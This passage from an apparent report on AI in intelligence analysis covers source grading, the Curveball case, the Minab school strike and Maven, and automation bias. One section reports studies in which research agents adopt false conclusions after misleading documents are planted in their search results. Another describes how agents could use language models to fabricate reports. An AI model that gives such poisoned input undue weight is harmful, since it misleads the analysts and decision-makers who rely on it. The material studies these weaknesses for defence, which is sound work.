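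If the analyst assumes that the report's errors have a heavy tail, so that the report is occasionally wildly wrong, a report of 100 moves the estimate less than a report of 60 does, because a mistake becomes the better explanation. If the analyst instead assumes that the port's traffic has the heavy tail, so that traffic can change suddenly, the estimate moves almost all the way to the reported figure.

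The port formula has a heavy tail on the side of the report. The chance that an unsound source would make the claim stays at q however improbable the claim is, so an improbable claim readily lowers confidence in the source. The analyst would have to raise the starting chance of missiles for the report to change the picture of the port more. With a starting chance of 10 per cent, the same message raises the chance of missiles to 80 per cent.

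Analysts should make this choice before the report arrives. Otherwise they can reject unwelcome reports by blaming the source and accept welcome ones by deciding that the port has changed. Past cases can guide the choice by showing, for example, how often odd messages on this channel proved true and how often similar ports changed their use. If both kinds of surprise are common, giving both sides heavy tails can produce two peaks in the estimate, one near 40 lorries and one near 100. The finished product should then describe both possibilities instead of averaging them.

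### Grading sources and comparing hypotheses

Agencies and armed forces had simpler methods for weighing reports long before they had AI. The Admiralty system, for example, rates each report's source with a letter and its content with a number.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
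| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

Rating the source separately from the claim is sensible, because a reliable person can pass on a false rumour and a liar can sometimes tell the truth. The port message might get F5, with F for the unknown speaker and 5 for the improbable claim.

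A report gets the number 1 when other sources confirm it, so circular reporting can raise a rumour to the highest grade. A 5 may mean only that the claim is surprising, so an analyst who marks the message down for its 5 and also starts from a 1 per cent chance of missiles has counted the same doubt twice. The letter covers the speaker's record but not the translation model's.

In the 1970s Michael Samet, a researcher for the US Army, asked intelligence officers to turn the grades into probabilities and found that the officers differed widely over what a grade meant. Other army research found that officers tended to pair letters with matching numbers, such as B with 2, which defeats the purpose of having two scales. Grades are still useful for sorting reports, but to estimate r, an agency should count how often a source's past reports proved right.

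The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed, deals with a different problem, analysts' tendency to look for evidence that supports their favourite explanation. In ACH, they list all the plausible explanations, mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each one, and prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it. Suppose the analyst learns three more things about the port message.

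| Evidence | Missiles | Joined messages | Planted message | Nickname |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The translation contains "missiles" | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The recording has no break | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The speaker has discussed cargo on this channel for years | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Satellite images show no extra guards | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |

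The alarming word in the first row doesn't help distinguish between the four explanations, but the other rows favour the nickname. ACH is therefore useful for deciding what to find out next. Its weakness is that the marks are subjective and unweighted. For example, an adversary might recruit a long-standing speaker, or leave missiles lightly guarded to avoid attention. The matrix also doesn't show whether two rows of evidence came from the same person.

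Duffield writes in *Analytic Standards in the Context of Military Intelligence* that techniques like ACH break a problem into parts and expose assumptions, but that criticism of them has persisted. In a 2018 experiment, the psychologist David Mandel and two colleagues compared intelligence analysts who had just learned ACH with others from the same cohort who had not. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but the other group's probabilities were slightly more accurate. Simple arithmetic helped much more. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up correctly, then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61 per cent.

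*AI and ML as a Strategic Force Multiplier*, an essay from the Greek foreign policy institute ELIAMEP, cites experiments by Martha Whitesmith as evidence that such techniques often fail to stop beliefs from becoming entrenched. The essay proposes that AI could take over some of the work. That would save time, but the experiments give little reason to expect that filling in the same matrix faster would improve analysts' judgments.

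### Curveball

Curveball, an engineer who had sought asylum in Germany, is the best-known example of an agency giving one source too much weight. His story about biological weapons laboratories on lorries supported the case for war in Iraq. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, German intelligence gave him two case officers and a team of chemists, biologists and other experts, who questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001. American files listed him as a "blue" source, meaning that American officers could not interview him.

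The Germans shared what Curveball told them, and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost a hundred reports based on it. An analyst in Washington had a large and detailed file, but all of it came from one man. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* describes a presidential commission's later finding that the official estimate of October 2002, which concluded that Iraq had biological weapons, was "based almost exclusively" on his information.

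In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the United Nations about the laboratories, citing four sources. Curveball was the main one. Another was an Iraqi major whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had identified as a fabricator nine months earlier, but nobody had attached the warning to his original report, so analysts kept using it. The commission found that nobody had told Powell about the doubts over Curveball.

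The port formula gives a rough idea of how much the apparent agreement mattered. Suppose an analyst started at 50 per cent, because Iraq had admitted to an earlier biological weapons programme. Suppose also that r was 0.5 and q was 0.3, because an asylum seeker has a reason to invent something valuable. One report then has a likelihood ratio of about 4. Curveball alone would raise the chance to 80 per cent, and four independent sources of that quality would raise it to 99.6 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how an analyst can become nearly certain from weak sources by wrongly treating them as independent and sound.

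Analysts also explained away evidence against him. Satellite images showed a wall across the route the lorries supposedly took at one site, and analysts suspected the Iraqis had put it there to deceive them. Considering this may have been reasonable, but a theory is very hard to disprove when analysts treat contrary evidence as further proof of deception.

The reasoning became circular again after the invasion. In spring 2003, American and Kurdish forces found trailers that resembled Curveball's description, and the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency announced that they were biological weapons plants. Investigators later concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen for weather balloons. The trailers were independent physical evidence, but the agencies' first interpretation of them relied on Curveball's account.

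Carnegie Endowment (2005) highlights a passage deep in the commission's report about two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" over Curveball's reliability. One of them had returned from Iraq in 2003 with serious doubts about Curveball's claims. In February 2011, Curveball told the Guardian that he had lied.

Better provenance would have helped with part of this. A shared source code could have shown that the hundred reports had one origin, and a link from the fabrication warning to the major's report could have kept his claims out of Powell's speech. But better provenance would not have shown that Curveball was lying. Someone still had to check his story and then persuade managers to listen.

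### Fabrication with AI

Curveball invented his story without AI. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer now at the RAND Corporation, warns that human agents may already be using language models to fabricate reports more easily. A dishonest agent could give a model the names of colleagues, the structure of the office and copies of past reports, then ask for new secrets that fit. A model running on the agent's own computer would leave no record with an outside company. Fabricators once needed an intelligence service's help to forge convincing photographs and documents, but they can now use image generators.

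In the port formula, fabrication lowers r and raises q. If q rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the chance of missiles after one message falls from 26 to about 12 per cent. Detail and consistency also lose much of their value as evidence, because a model can now produce an elaborate false story in minutes. They used to be a sign of honesty because few people could keep up such a story for months.

Fabricated calls could affect intercepts even more. Mulligan imagines an adversary that generates ten convincing fake phone calls for every real one of intelligence value. If an analyst could not tell them apart, r would be about 9 per cent, and with q still at 0.1, the port message would raise the chance of missiles from 1 per cent to only about 2 per cent. A human agent who knew which calls really took place could restore most of the lost value without knowing what anyone said in them.

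Mulligan suggests using AI to check agents as well. One system he cites distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do worse in the field. Even at 98 per cent accuracy, if 5 of 100 agents were fabricators, the system would flag about 5 fabricators and 2 honest agents. An agency could use such a result as a reason to investigate an agent, but should not dismiss the agent because of it.

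He also argues that people should change their minds less in response to a message designed to persuade them, since they cannot tell whether they were persuaded because it is true or because it is skillfully written. This is good advice for reading text from an AI assistant too. His preference for face-to-face contact is less reassuring, because German officers questioned Curveball in person for 20 months.

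### How language models weigh a surprising document

Language models often give a surprising document too much weight. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested AI research agents on 100 questions. Without interference, none of the agents' reports endorsed the false conclusions chosen for the test, but 54.7 per cent did when the researchers added one misleading document to the search results. Adding up to four more raised the share by only a few percentage points.

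Agents adopted the false conclusion in 85.5 per cent of cases when the documents arrived just before they wrote the report, against 40.5 per cent when they had the documents from the start. Documents in the style of a research paper misled them more often (61 per cent) than social media posts did (37.5 per cent). The study used only documents that five models, including the three that ran these agents, had correctly identified as misleading when asked to check them. Asking an agent to verify its evidence, or having another agent check the finished report, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

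In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) placed one false article at the top of the search results in an artificial internet that also contained truthful articles. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 per cent, yet it hardly searched more, averaging 6.61 tool uses instead of 6.45. Accuracy among a small group of people using the same search system fell only from 98 to 93 per cent. GPT-5 was the newest model tested, so current models may do better.

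In both these results and Naphade's finding that models usually follow the majority of their documents, a model's answer can depend on features that have little to do with the strength of the evidence, even though the two may seem to conflict. The port message could have too much influence if it appears first in the search results and too little if it is one of 50.

One cause is that models give too little weight to their prior estimates. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured this by giving models arithmetic questions along with an answer from an outside source. Bayes' rule gives the prior odds a weight of 1, but the models gave theirs between 0.20 and 0.65. If an assistant treated the port message in the same way, it would put the chance of missiles at 64 to 93 per cent instead of 26. One report would then count as much as about one and a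 half to two independent reports should. Intelligence analysis is very different from arithmetic, so the size of the error may differ.

*AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a similar failure and a remedy. Researchers gave a model 25 facts supporting a strong prior belief and 25 against it. The model's own estimate dropped to 0.51, as if it had no prior. When software combined the prior and the evidence with an explicit Bayesian calculation, the result was 0.74. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that more capable models tend to follow Bayes' rule more closely, but Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models still generally violate it.

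Models also give little weight to a source's reliability. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, told 13 models that a named news site had given a different answer to a question. How far the models changed their answers barely correlated with the site's reliability (0.03) and only slightly more with its popularity (0.07). Larger and newer models, up to GPT-5, were no better. Asking the models to rate the source before answering raised the correlation with reliability only to 0.089. Their ratings were moderately accurate, but the models did not make full use of them when answering.

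Broad categories of source have more influence. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models, which generally preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. An intelligence assistant might similarly give an official-looking cable more weight than its source's record justifies, then favour a conflicting rumour because it appears twice.

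Metales and colleagues tested the effect of copied reports, using false claims about invented people. Phi4, a small model, accepted 21 per cent of the claims when given one report and 90 per cent when given three identical reports from different outlets. A note explaining that all three reprinted one story made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim when it had the note, but accepted all of them when the three reports had different wording and no note. Clear provenance can therefore help, but only if the model uses it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar problem in medicine, where models could recognise that several papers came from one clinical trial but still gave them too much weight.

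The best recent models can do the calculation when they have all the numbers. Shao and colleagues told models how reliable each report was and how strongly reports from the same source depended on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right weight to agreeing reports. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, counted three reports that were effectively copies as 2.9 independent ones, and GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to its starting probability.

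Telling a model to count each source only once improved or reduced accuracy, depending on the model and the reports. The instruction improved Haiku's answers when the reports were copies. It made Opus and Sol less accurate when reports with the same source label were independent, because both models followed the instruction and ignored useful evidence. An agency should therefore test such an instruction on its own model before adopting it.

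Removing known copies before the model reads the evidence is safer. When Metales and colleagues showed phi4 one report from each group of detected copies, the share of copied lies it accepted fell from at least 57 per cent to 9 per cent, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by only 2.4 percentage points. The agency should keep the removed copies on file, since a later version may contain a new detail. An analyst can then set the starting chance and the reliability of each source, and ordinary software can apply Bayes' rule. The audit trail will contain every number used to calculate the answer, so a colleague who disagrees with one can change it and see the new result.

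## Getting a flagged item to the person who decides

An analyst can assess an unusual report correctly and still change nothing if the report doesn't reach the decision-maker. Someone has to deliver it, along with any doubts about it, before that person acts. The agency should decide in advance who does this and what everyone else must do while they wait.

### What to do with an unusual item

ICD 505 lets staff reject AI findings "when appropriate", but the published directives do not list what can happen to an odd source item. The table gives one workable set of rules, several of which can apply to the same item at once.

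| Action | Rule | Who may override it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it unchanged | Store the original under its own identifier, and put every correction in a new, linked version | A records officer with a legal reason to delete it, who logs the deletion |
| Mark it | Attach the reason for doubt, with a name and date, and make every later system display it | An analyst who has resolved the doubt; the old mark stays in the history |
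| Seek corroboration | Ask for evidence that could separate the possible explanations and has a different origin | The head of the analytic team, if the request would expose a source or cost too much |
| Refer it to an analyst | Send it to a named person with a deadline, then to a supervisor if nobody answers | The supervisor, who may reassign the item but not drop it |
| Hold dependent action | Suspend any action that would do serious harm if the doubtful fact were false | The official who answers for the action, in writing, after reading the item |
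| Close it | Record the explanation, the evidence for it and what would reopen the case | Anyone with access who has new evidence |

For the message about missiles at the quiet port, the agency would keep the recording, mark the word "missiles" as doubtful and send the message to the analyst who covers that coast, perhaps with a deadline of four hours. The analyst would ask a linguist to listen to the recording and an imagery specialist to look at the docks. A commander who wanted to strike a warehouse at the port because of the message would have to wait. The agency could still warn friendly ships to stay away, because a mistaken warning does little harm and the agency can say the warning is based on one message.

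A hold is worthwhile if the chance that the doubt is justified, multiplied by the harm of acting wrongly, is greater than the harm of waiting. Suppose an official considers a mistaken strike 500 times as bad as a day's delay, and a day is long enough to settle the doubt. A hold is then worthwhile if the chance that the doubt is justified is above 0.2 per cent. If the target is a lorry that will be gone in an hour, and losing it would be a fifth as bad as a mistaken strike, the chance would have to be above 20 per cent. Holds are therefore much easier to justify for fixed buildings than for moving targets.

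An adversary can also use holds to delay an operation by planting doubts. Deadlines and named officials limit this, but the agency has to decide what happens if a deadline passes without an answer. In that case, an irreversible action should stay on hold until the responsible official overrides the hold by name, while other actions can go ahead.

Staff who close an item should be able to record it as unresolved. If the only choices are "true" and "error", a busy analyst will probably mark the port message as an error. If developers later train the triage system on closed items, it would then rank similar messages lower. Staff also should not close items that obstruct their own plans.

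### The strike on the school at Minab

Two cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in Iran's Hormozgan province, on 28 February 2026. It was the first day of Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Some other counts are higher, and a separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died.

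The building was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The images also showed that nearby watchtowers were gone and that the building had three public entrances, a sports field painted on asphalt, and blue and pink walls. Officials told the newspaper that the building had not always been a school, and it is unclear exactly when the school opened. By 2026 the school was easy to find. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites Reuters as reporting that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned it up.

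In 2019 an American analyst used a digital intelligence tool to flag changes at the site, Bloomberg reported in June 2026, citing people familiar with an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. The tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated the database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises this account from the version in the Los Angeles Times.

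The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the MIDB database, still labelled the building as military when it passed the target to Central Command, the American command for the Middle East. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, adds that the images used were seven years old. MIDB dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and congressional auditors pointed out problems with the system in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB.

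Two further checks might have caught the error. The first is target vetting, an optional process that confirms the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign.

The other is an assessment by specialists in preventing civilian harm. Bloomberg reported that these specialists did not assess the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. Newswav's *Trump officials scrapped Pentagon blueprint to avoid civilian war casualties* quotes one adviser, Wes Bryant, who lost his post at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre in job cuts in 2025. The shortage of expertise began before these cuts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general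 who first led Project Maven, said targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

Reviewers had little time for each target. The Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines military data and recommends targets, reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Bloomberg's sources said it cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) puts the total struck at more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of over 340 a day.

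Checking 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. That is a modest number for a campaign of this size, and planners could have checked a fixed building weeks beforehand. But the check would have helped only if the reviewer had looked at new evidence, such as a recent satellite image, because rereading the database entry would have revealed nothing wrong.

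### The dispute over AI's role

The first detailed reports blamed people. In March, a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said that the school was on the American target list, probably because of an intelligence error. Semafor's sources blamed lists that people had compiled. Semafor explained that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, but the Minab complex was a fixed site that the military had identified long before.

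In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for Maven. Its sources said that Maven's recommendations for attack on the first day included the site, and that some Central Command staff put too much confidence in the system's recommendations. Some had expected Maven to flag an outdated record. Palantir has denied responsibility for the strike. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that, in his own assessment, a person had made the final decision.

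Most of these accounts are compatible. People may have put the building on the list, software may have recommended it from that list, and a commander may have approved it. Whether the strike would have happened without Maven is still disputed. It might have, since the building was already on the list. But staff assembling the list by hand would have spent longer on each target, and would have had no reason to think that software was checking the records for them.

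Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking only whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow, because AI can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgments. Lawfare says bad data probably led to the strike, and similarly warns that AI spreads the effects of bad data faster and further. Both arguments fit the reported facts, but they would also fit if staff had ignored Maven's advice and taken the target straight from the old list.

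Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. These commonly quoted figures are less relevant here because they are old and measure how well software recognises things in images. The label at Minab came from a database, so a system with perfect recognition could still have repeated it unless it also compared the label with a new image.

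An audit trail could settle much of this. It would show whether Maven ranked the site or just displayed it, which image the reviewer saw and how old it was, how long the review took, and whether anyone requested vetting. The Pentagon began an investigation in March but had not published its findings by late October. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported in July, citing CNN, that the military had also delayed a related intelligence review. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November midterm elections. The government has not formally accepted responsibility, although the head of Central Command testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

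The military has changed the software and the procedure. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Planners use more open-source information about civilian activity near targets and must refresh planned targets more thoroughly before a strike.

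Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. This limit is sensible, because otherwise an adversary could label a barracks as a school on a public map and wait for the software to remove it from the target list. But it means that a flag in Maven, like the 2019 note, could leave the error in place. Both are warnings in one tool about an error in another, and a person still has to correct the database.

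### Carrying a correction to every record

Tim Kaine, a member of the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote to the defense secretary in July that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a target after the analyst raised concerns. Kaine (2026) asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting such concerns and which ones then trigger a review of the target. An agency needs both, because a report only starts the process. Any correction then has to reach the official record, every copy of it, and every pending decision that relies on it.

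Software can find these by following provenance links forward from the disputed fact, as it could with the mistranslated port message.

1. Find every record of the same fact. Databases may use different identifiers for one building, so the search should also match coordinates.
2. List everything that someone derived from those records or relied on when making a decision.
3. Do the same for each item on the list, and continue until the search finds nothing new.
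4. Sort the results by urgency, with actions that nobody can undo at the top.
5. Notify the person responsible for each one, and go to that person's superior if no reply arrives in time.

The following invented example shows what the search might find if an analyst reported that a listed barracks had become a school.

| What relies on the old fact | How it is linked | What the person responsible does |
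|---|---|---|
| The strike schedule | Includes a target from the approved list | Suspends the strike |
| The approved target list | Takes its entry from the target file | Marks the target as disputed |
| The software's recommendation | Used the list and the database | Withdraws it and runs the request again |
| The target file | Copies the building's description from the database | Adds the analyst's note and asks for new images |
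| The database entry | Holds the original description | Marks it as disputed until someone confirms the change |
| A finished product on the base | Cites the database | Issues a correction if the change is confirmed |

In this example, the analyst's note links to the database entry it contradicts. Without that link, the search would have nowhere to start, as seems to have happened in 2019. The lack of such a link also kept the Iraqi major's false claims in use before the Iraq War.

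The software should immediately show everyone who uses a description that it is disputed, but leave the official version unchanged until someone has checked it. This guards against planted corrections as well as honest mistakes. A commander who sees "disputed since 2019: possible school" has enough information to order a new image, even if nobody yet knows which description is right.

The search will miss some copies. A planner may have pasted the building's description into a slide, or may remember it. A second search just before the action helps. Software can use each scheduled target's coordinates to look for any dispute or new evidence about that place, even if no one linked it to the target. This search would also catch a list that someone made from an old copy after the first correction went out.

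Repeated reviews can also make old evidence look fresh. Three reviewers who confirm a target from the same image provide little more evidence than one. The database should therefore store the date of the newest evidence separately from the date of the last review. If 1 per cent of the buildings on a target list change use each year, then among 1,000 targets whose latest images are seven years old, about 68 will have changed. Nobody has published the real rate, but even 0.1 per cent a year would leave about seven wrong targets on the list.

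All of this takes time, and a fact that many products cite could produce hundreds of notices. Most would concern old reports that no longer influence anyone. The agency can send those in a weekly summary and interrupt people only when a pending action depends on the fact.

### How people respond to advice and alarms

A notice is useful only if it leads someone to stop. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's advice when other evidence contradicts it, or to assume that nothing is wrong because the system has raised no alarm. Staff who expected Maven to flag outdated records would have made the second mistake.

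Both mistakes appeared in a 1999 experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues, who had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some students had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, they noticed the event only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they took it about 65 per cent of the time, although reliable gauges in front of them contradicted the aid.

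Wrong suggestions from AI can mislead professionals too. In 2023 the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82 per cent of the time with a right suggestion and 46 per cent with a wrong one. Experience helped a lot, but wrong suggestions still made even these radiologists much less accurate. An intelligence analyst often has less to go on than a radiologist, who has the whole image on the screen.

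People also miss items more often when they are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had volunteers look for tools in images resembling baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did. Volunteers who rarely found a tool gave up sooner, though the tools were no harder to see.

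This could reduce the advantage of setting a detector's threshold loosely. In the earlier example of a million items, a loose threshold caught 19 of the 20 important ones and a strict threshold caught 10, but only about 1 flag in 260 mattered at the loose threshold, compared with 1 in 11 at the strict one. If reviewers missed 30 per cent of the important items among the loose flags and 16 per cent among the strict ones (the miss rate in Wolfe's test when a tenth of the images contained a tool), they would recognise about 13 and 8. The loose threshold's advantage would shrink from nine items to five. Reviewers could miss a larger share of the important items among the loose flags, since these items are rarer there than tools were in any of Wolfe's tests.

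Alert fatigue makes matters worse, because people who receive many unhelpful warnings begin to dismiss all of them. In a study of 112 primary care clinicians published in 2017, Jessica Ancker, a researcher in medical informatics, and colleagues found that the likelihood of a clinician accepting an automatic reminder about a patient fell by 30 per cent for each additional reminder during a visit. It also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose. The study was observational, so busy visits may explain part of the effect. Still, it suggests that an agency should send one notice about a disputed building and update it, instead of sending a new one each time a copy turns up.

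Reviewers could also become less attentive if every notice looks equally urgent. The person who receives a notice about a strike planned for tomorrow should have to answer it before approving anything else, while a notice about an old report can wait in a list. An agency can keep interruptions rare only if it limits who may send them, but that limit may also hold back a notice that later proves important. The analyst of 2019 was presumably too junior to interrupt a commander, and nobody had reason to think the matter urgent at the time.

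### Time pressure and the order of work

The effect of time pressure may depend on when people see automated advice. The psychologists Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey gave volunteers either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage, with or without an automated aid. When the advice came before the inspection, having less time made people less accurate with or without the aid. When the advice came afterward, having less time hurt only those without the aid. Inspecting an X-ray for seconds is very different from reviewing a target file for minutes, but looking first would be easy to try. A reviewer could look at a recent image of a site and record what it seems to be before seeing the label or the recommendation.

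Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, describes slower effects in *Judgment Under Tempo*, a September 2026 essay in the CIA's in-house journal. He argues that platforms that reward speed and easily readable results can gradually make it harder for analysts to reach a deeper understanding or to hold back from a conclusion. These pressures "rarely manifest as immediate error", so an office could get faster for years without any sign of trouble. The mistake in the Minab record likewise did no visible harm until the day of the strike.

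Edmondson wants analysts to choose their approach to a problem explicitly. An agency could apply this by having them record whether a judgment is a quick reading of existing files or a fresh assessment of the evidence. A commander could then see when staff had "revalidated" a target only by rereading its file, without reassessing the evidence.

Targeting software also extends the delegation that Martin describes between decision-makers and their intelligence services. If the press reports are right, commanders at Minab relied on staff to verify the target, some staff relied on Maven to detect outdated records, and Maven used a database that nobody had updated. Each person could reasonably believe that someone or something else had checked. The remedy is to record who confirmed each building's current use and from what evidence, so that a blank entry shows that nobody confirmed it.

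### Whether explanations and training help

Explaining an AI's advice may not help reviewers catch its errors. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this with tasks such as judging the tone of reviews and answering questions from a law school entrance exam. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The AI systems were much weaker than current ones, but more fluent explanations could well make the problem worse. Pfaff (2026) raises this concern about intelligence work in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, arguing that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative.

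An explanation is more useful if it gives the reviewer something to check. From "The latest image is seven years old, and one analyst disputes this label," the reviewer can see what to check next, whereas "This site is a naval facility with high confidence" encourages the reviewer to agree. The software can produce either sentence without reasoning well, but it needs access to the image date and the analyst's note to produce the first.

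Another approach is to make people think before they can accept advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and two colleagues compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people decide first, wait for the advice or ask to see it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations alone did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An agency that chooses its software by asking analysts which version they like could therefore pick the one they make the most mistakes with.

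Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, calls for AI literacy training for analysts who combine all types of intelligence. This is reasonable, since an analyst who doesn't know that a search assistant reads only ten documents can't allow for that limit. But the content of the training matters. In 2008 the psychologists Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated aid. Those who experienced a few of the aid's failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who were only told that it could fail, though still not completely.

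A little knowledge of AI may be harmful. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little more knowledge were the most inclined to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to training, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but an agency should still test whether a short introductory course makes its analysts more careful or only more confident.

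A useful exercise would give analysts a mix of correct and incorrect outputs from the system they actually use, along with the source items and a realistic deadline. The instructor should count both the errors analysts accept and the correct outputs they reject, because an analyst could catch every error by rejecting everything, which would be useless. Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are wrong. An analyst who rejects 8 of those and 5 of the 90 correct ones is doing well. Another who rejects 9 wrong outputs and 45 correct ones has caught one more error but made 40 more false rejections.

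The analyst at Minab noticed the change, so training analysts would not have been enough. The commanders and staff who approve actions need practice too. They could rehearse a strike in which they are told of a doubt about one building an hour before launch. They would have to find the original note, decide whether to hold, and write down their reason if they go ahead.

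## Auditing and testing the whole workflow

A rehearsed strike tests how people respond to a doubt someone has raised, but an audit also has to find doubts and warnings that never reached anyone. To do this, the auditor needs the record of each step and a way to test whether important items get through.

### Tracing in both directions

An auditor can start at either end of the record. In a backward trace, the auditor picks judgments from finished products, some at random and some for their importance, confirms that nobody has altered the log, and follows each judgment back through the draft, the search and the translation to its source items. For a sentence about missiles at the port, the auditor would compare the wording with the translated message, ask a linguist to listen to the recording, and check whether other supporting reports came from the same speaker. This can catch overstated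 claims, mistranslations and circular reporting.

A backward trace often misses what the product left out. If the search assistant never returned the port message, a statement that there was no sign of weapons would still pass, because the cited reports support it. An auditor who read the search log closely might notice the message in sixtieth place. But if software had removed the message as a duplicate before indexing, it would not be in any search log.

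In a forward trace, the auditor takes a sample of the source items that arrived and follows each one until it reaches a product or stops. If an item stops, the auditor checks what stopped it and whether that was right. The sample has to come from the records made at collection, because the search index is missing anything that earlier steps removed. An auditor who started from the recording of the port message would find the filter that deleted it.

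Financial auditors also work in both directions. They check that equipment listed in the accounts exists, and they walk through the building to check that the equipment they see is in the accounts. Only the second check, which they call "floor-to-book", can reveal a missing entry. An accounting firm recommended adding this check to the annual inventory at the NGA, according to the NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The recommendation was about property, but the agency could check its handling of images in the same way.

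Most forward traces will end at a correct decision to ignore something. If 20 items in 1,000,000 matter, a random sample of 400 will include at least one of them less than 1 per cent of the time. The auditor can improve these odds by sampling more from groups where mistakes are likely. Suppose the translation model marked a word as uncertain in 2,000 of the million items, and 5 of the 20 important items are among them. A sample of 400 from this group would include at least one of the five about 67 per cent of the time. The auditor should still take some items from elsewhere, because the choice of groups depends on guesses about what goes wrong.

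Auditors should also check items that staff set aside on purpose, such as reports they closed as errors. Suppose an office closed 200 unusual messages as transcription errors, and a linguist listens to 50 of the recordings and finds that 5 of the transcripts were correct. Then about 20 of the 200 closures were probably wrong, though with such a small sample the true number could easily be half or double that.

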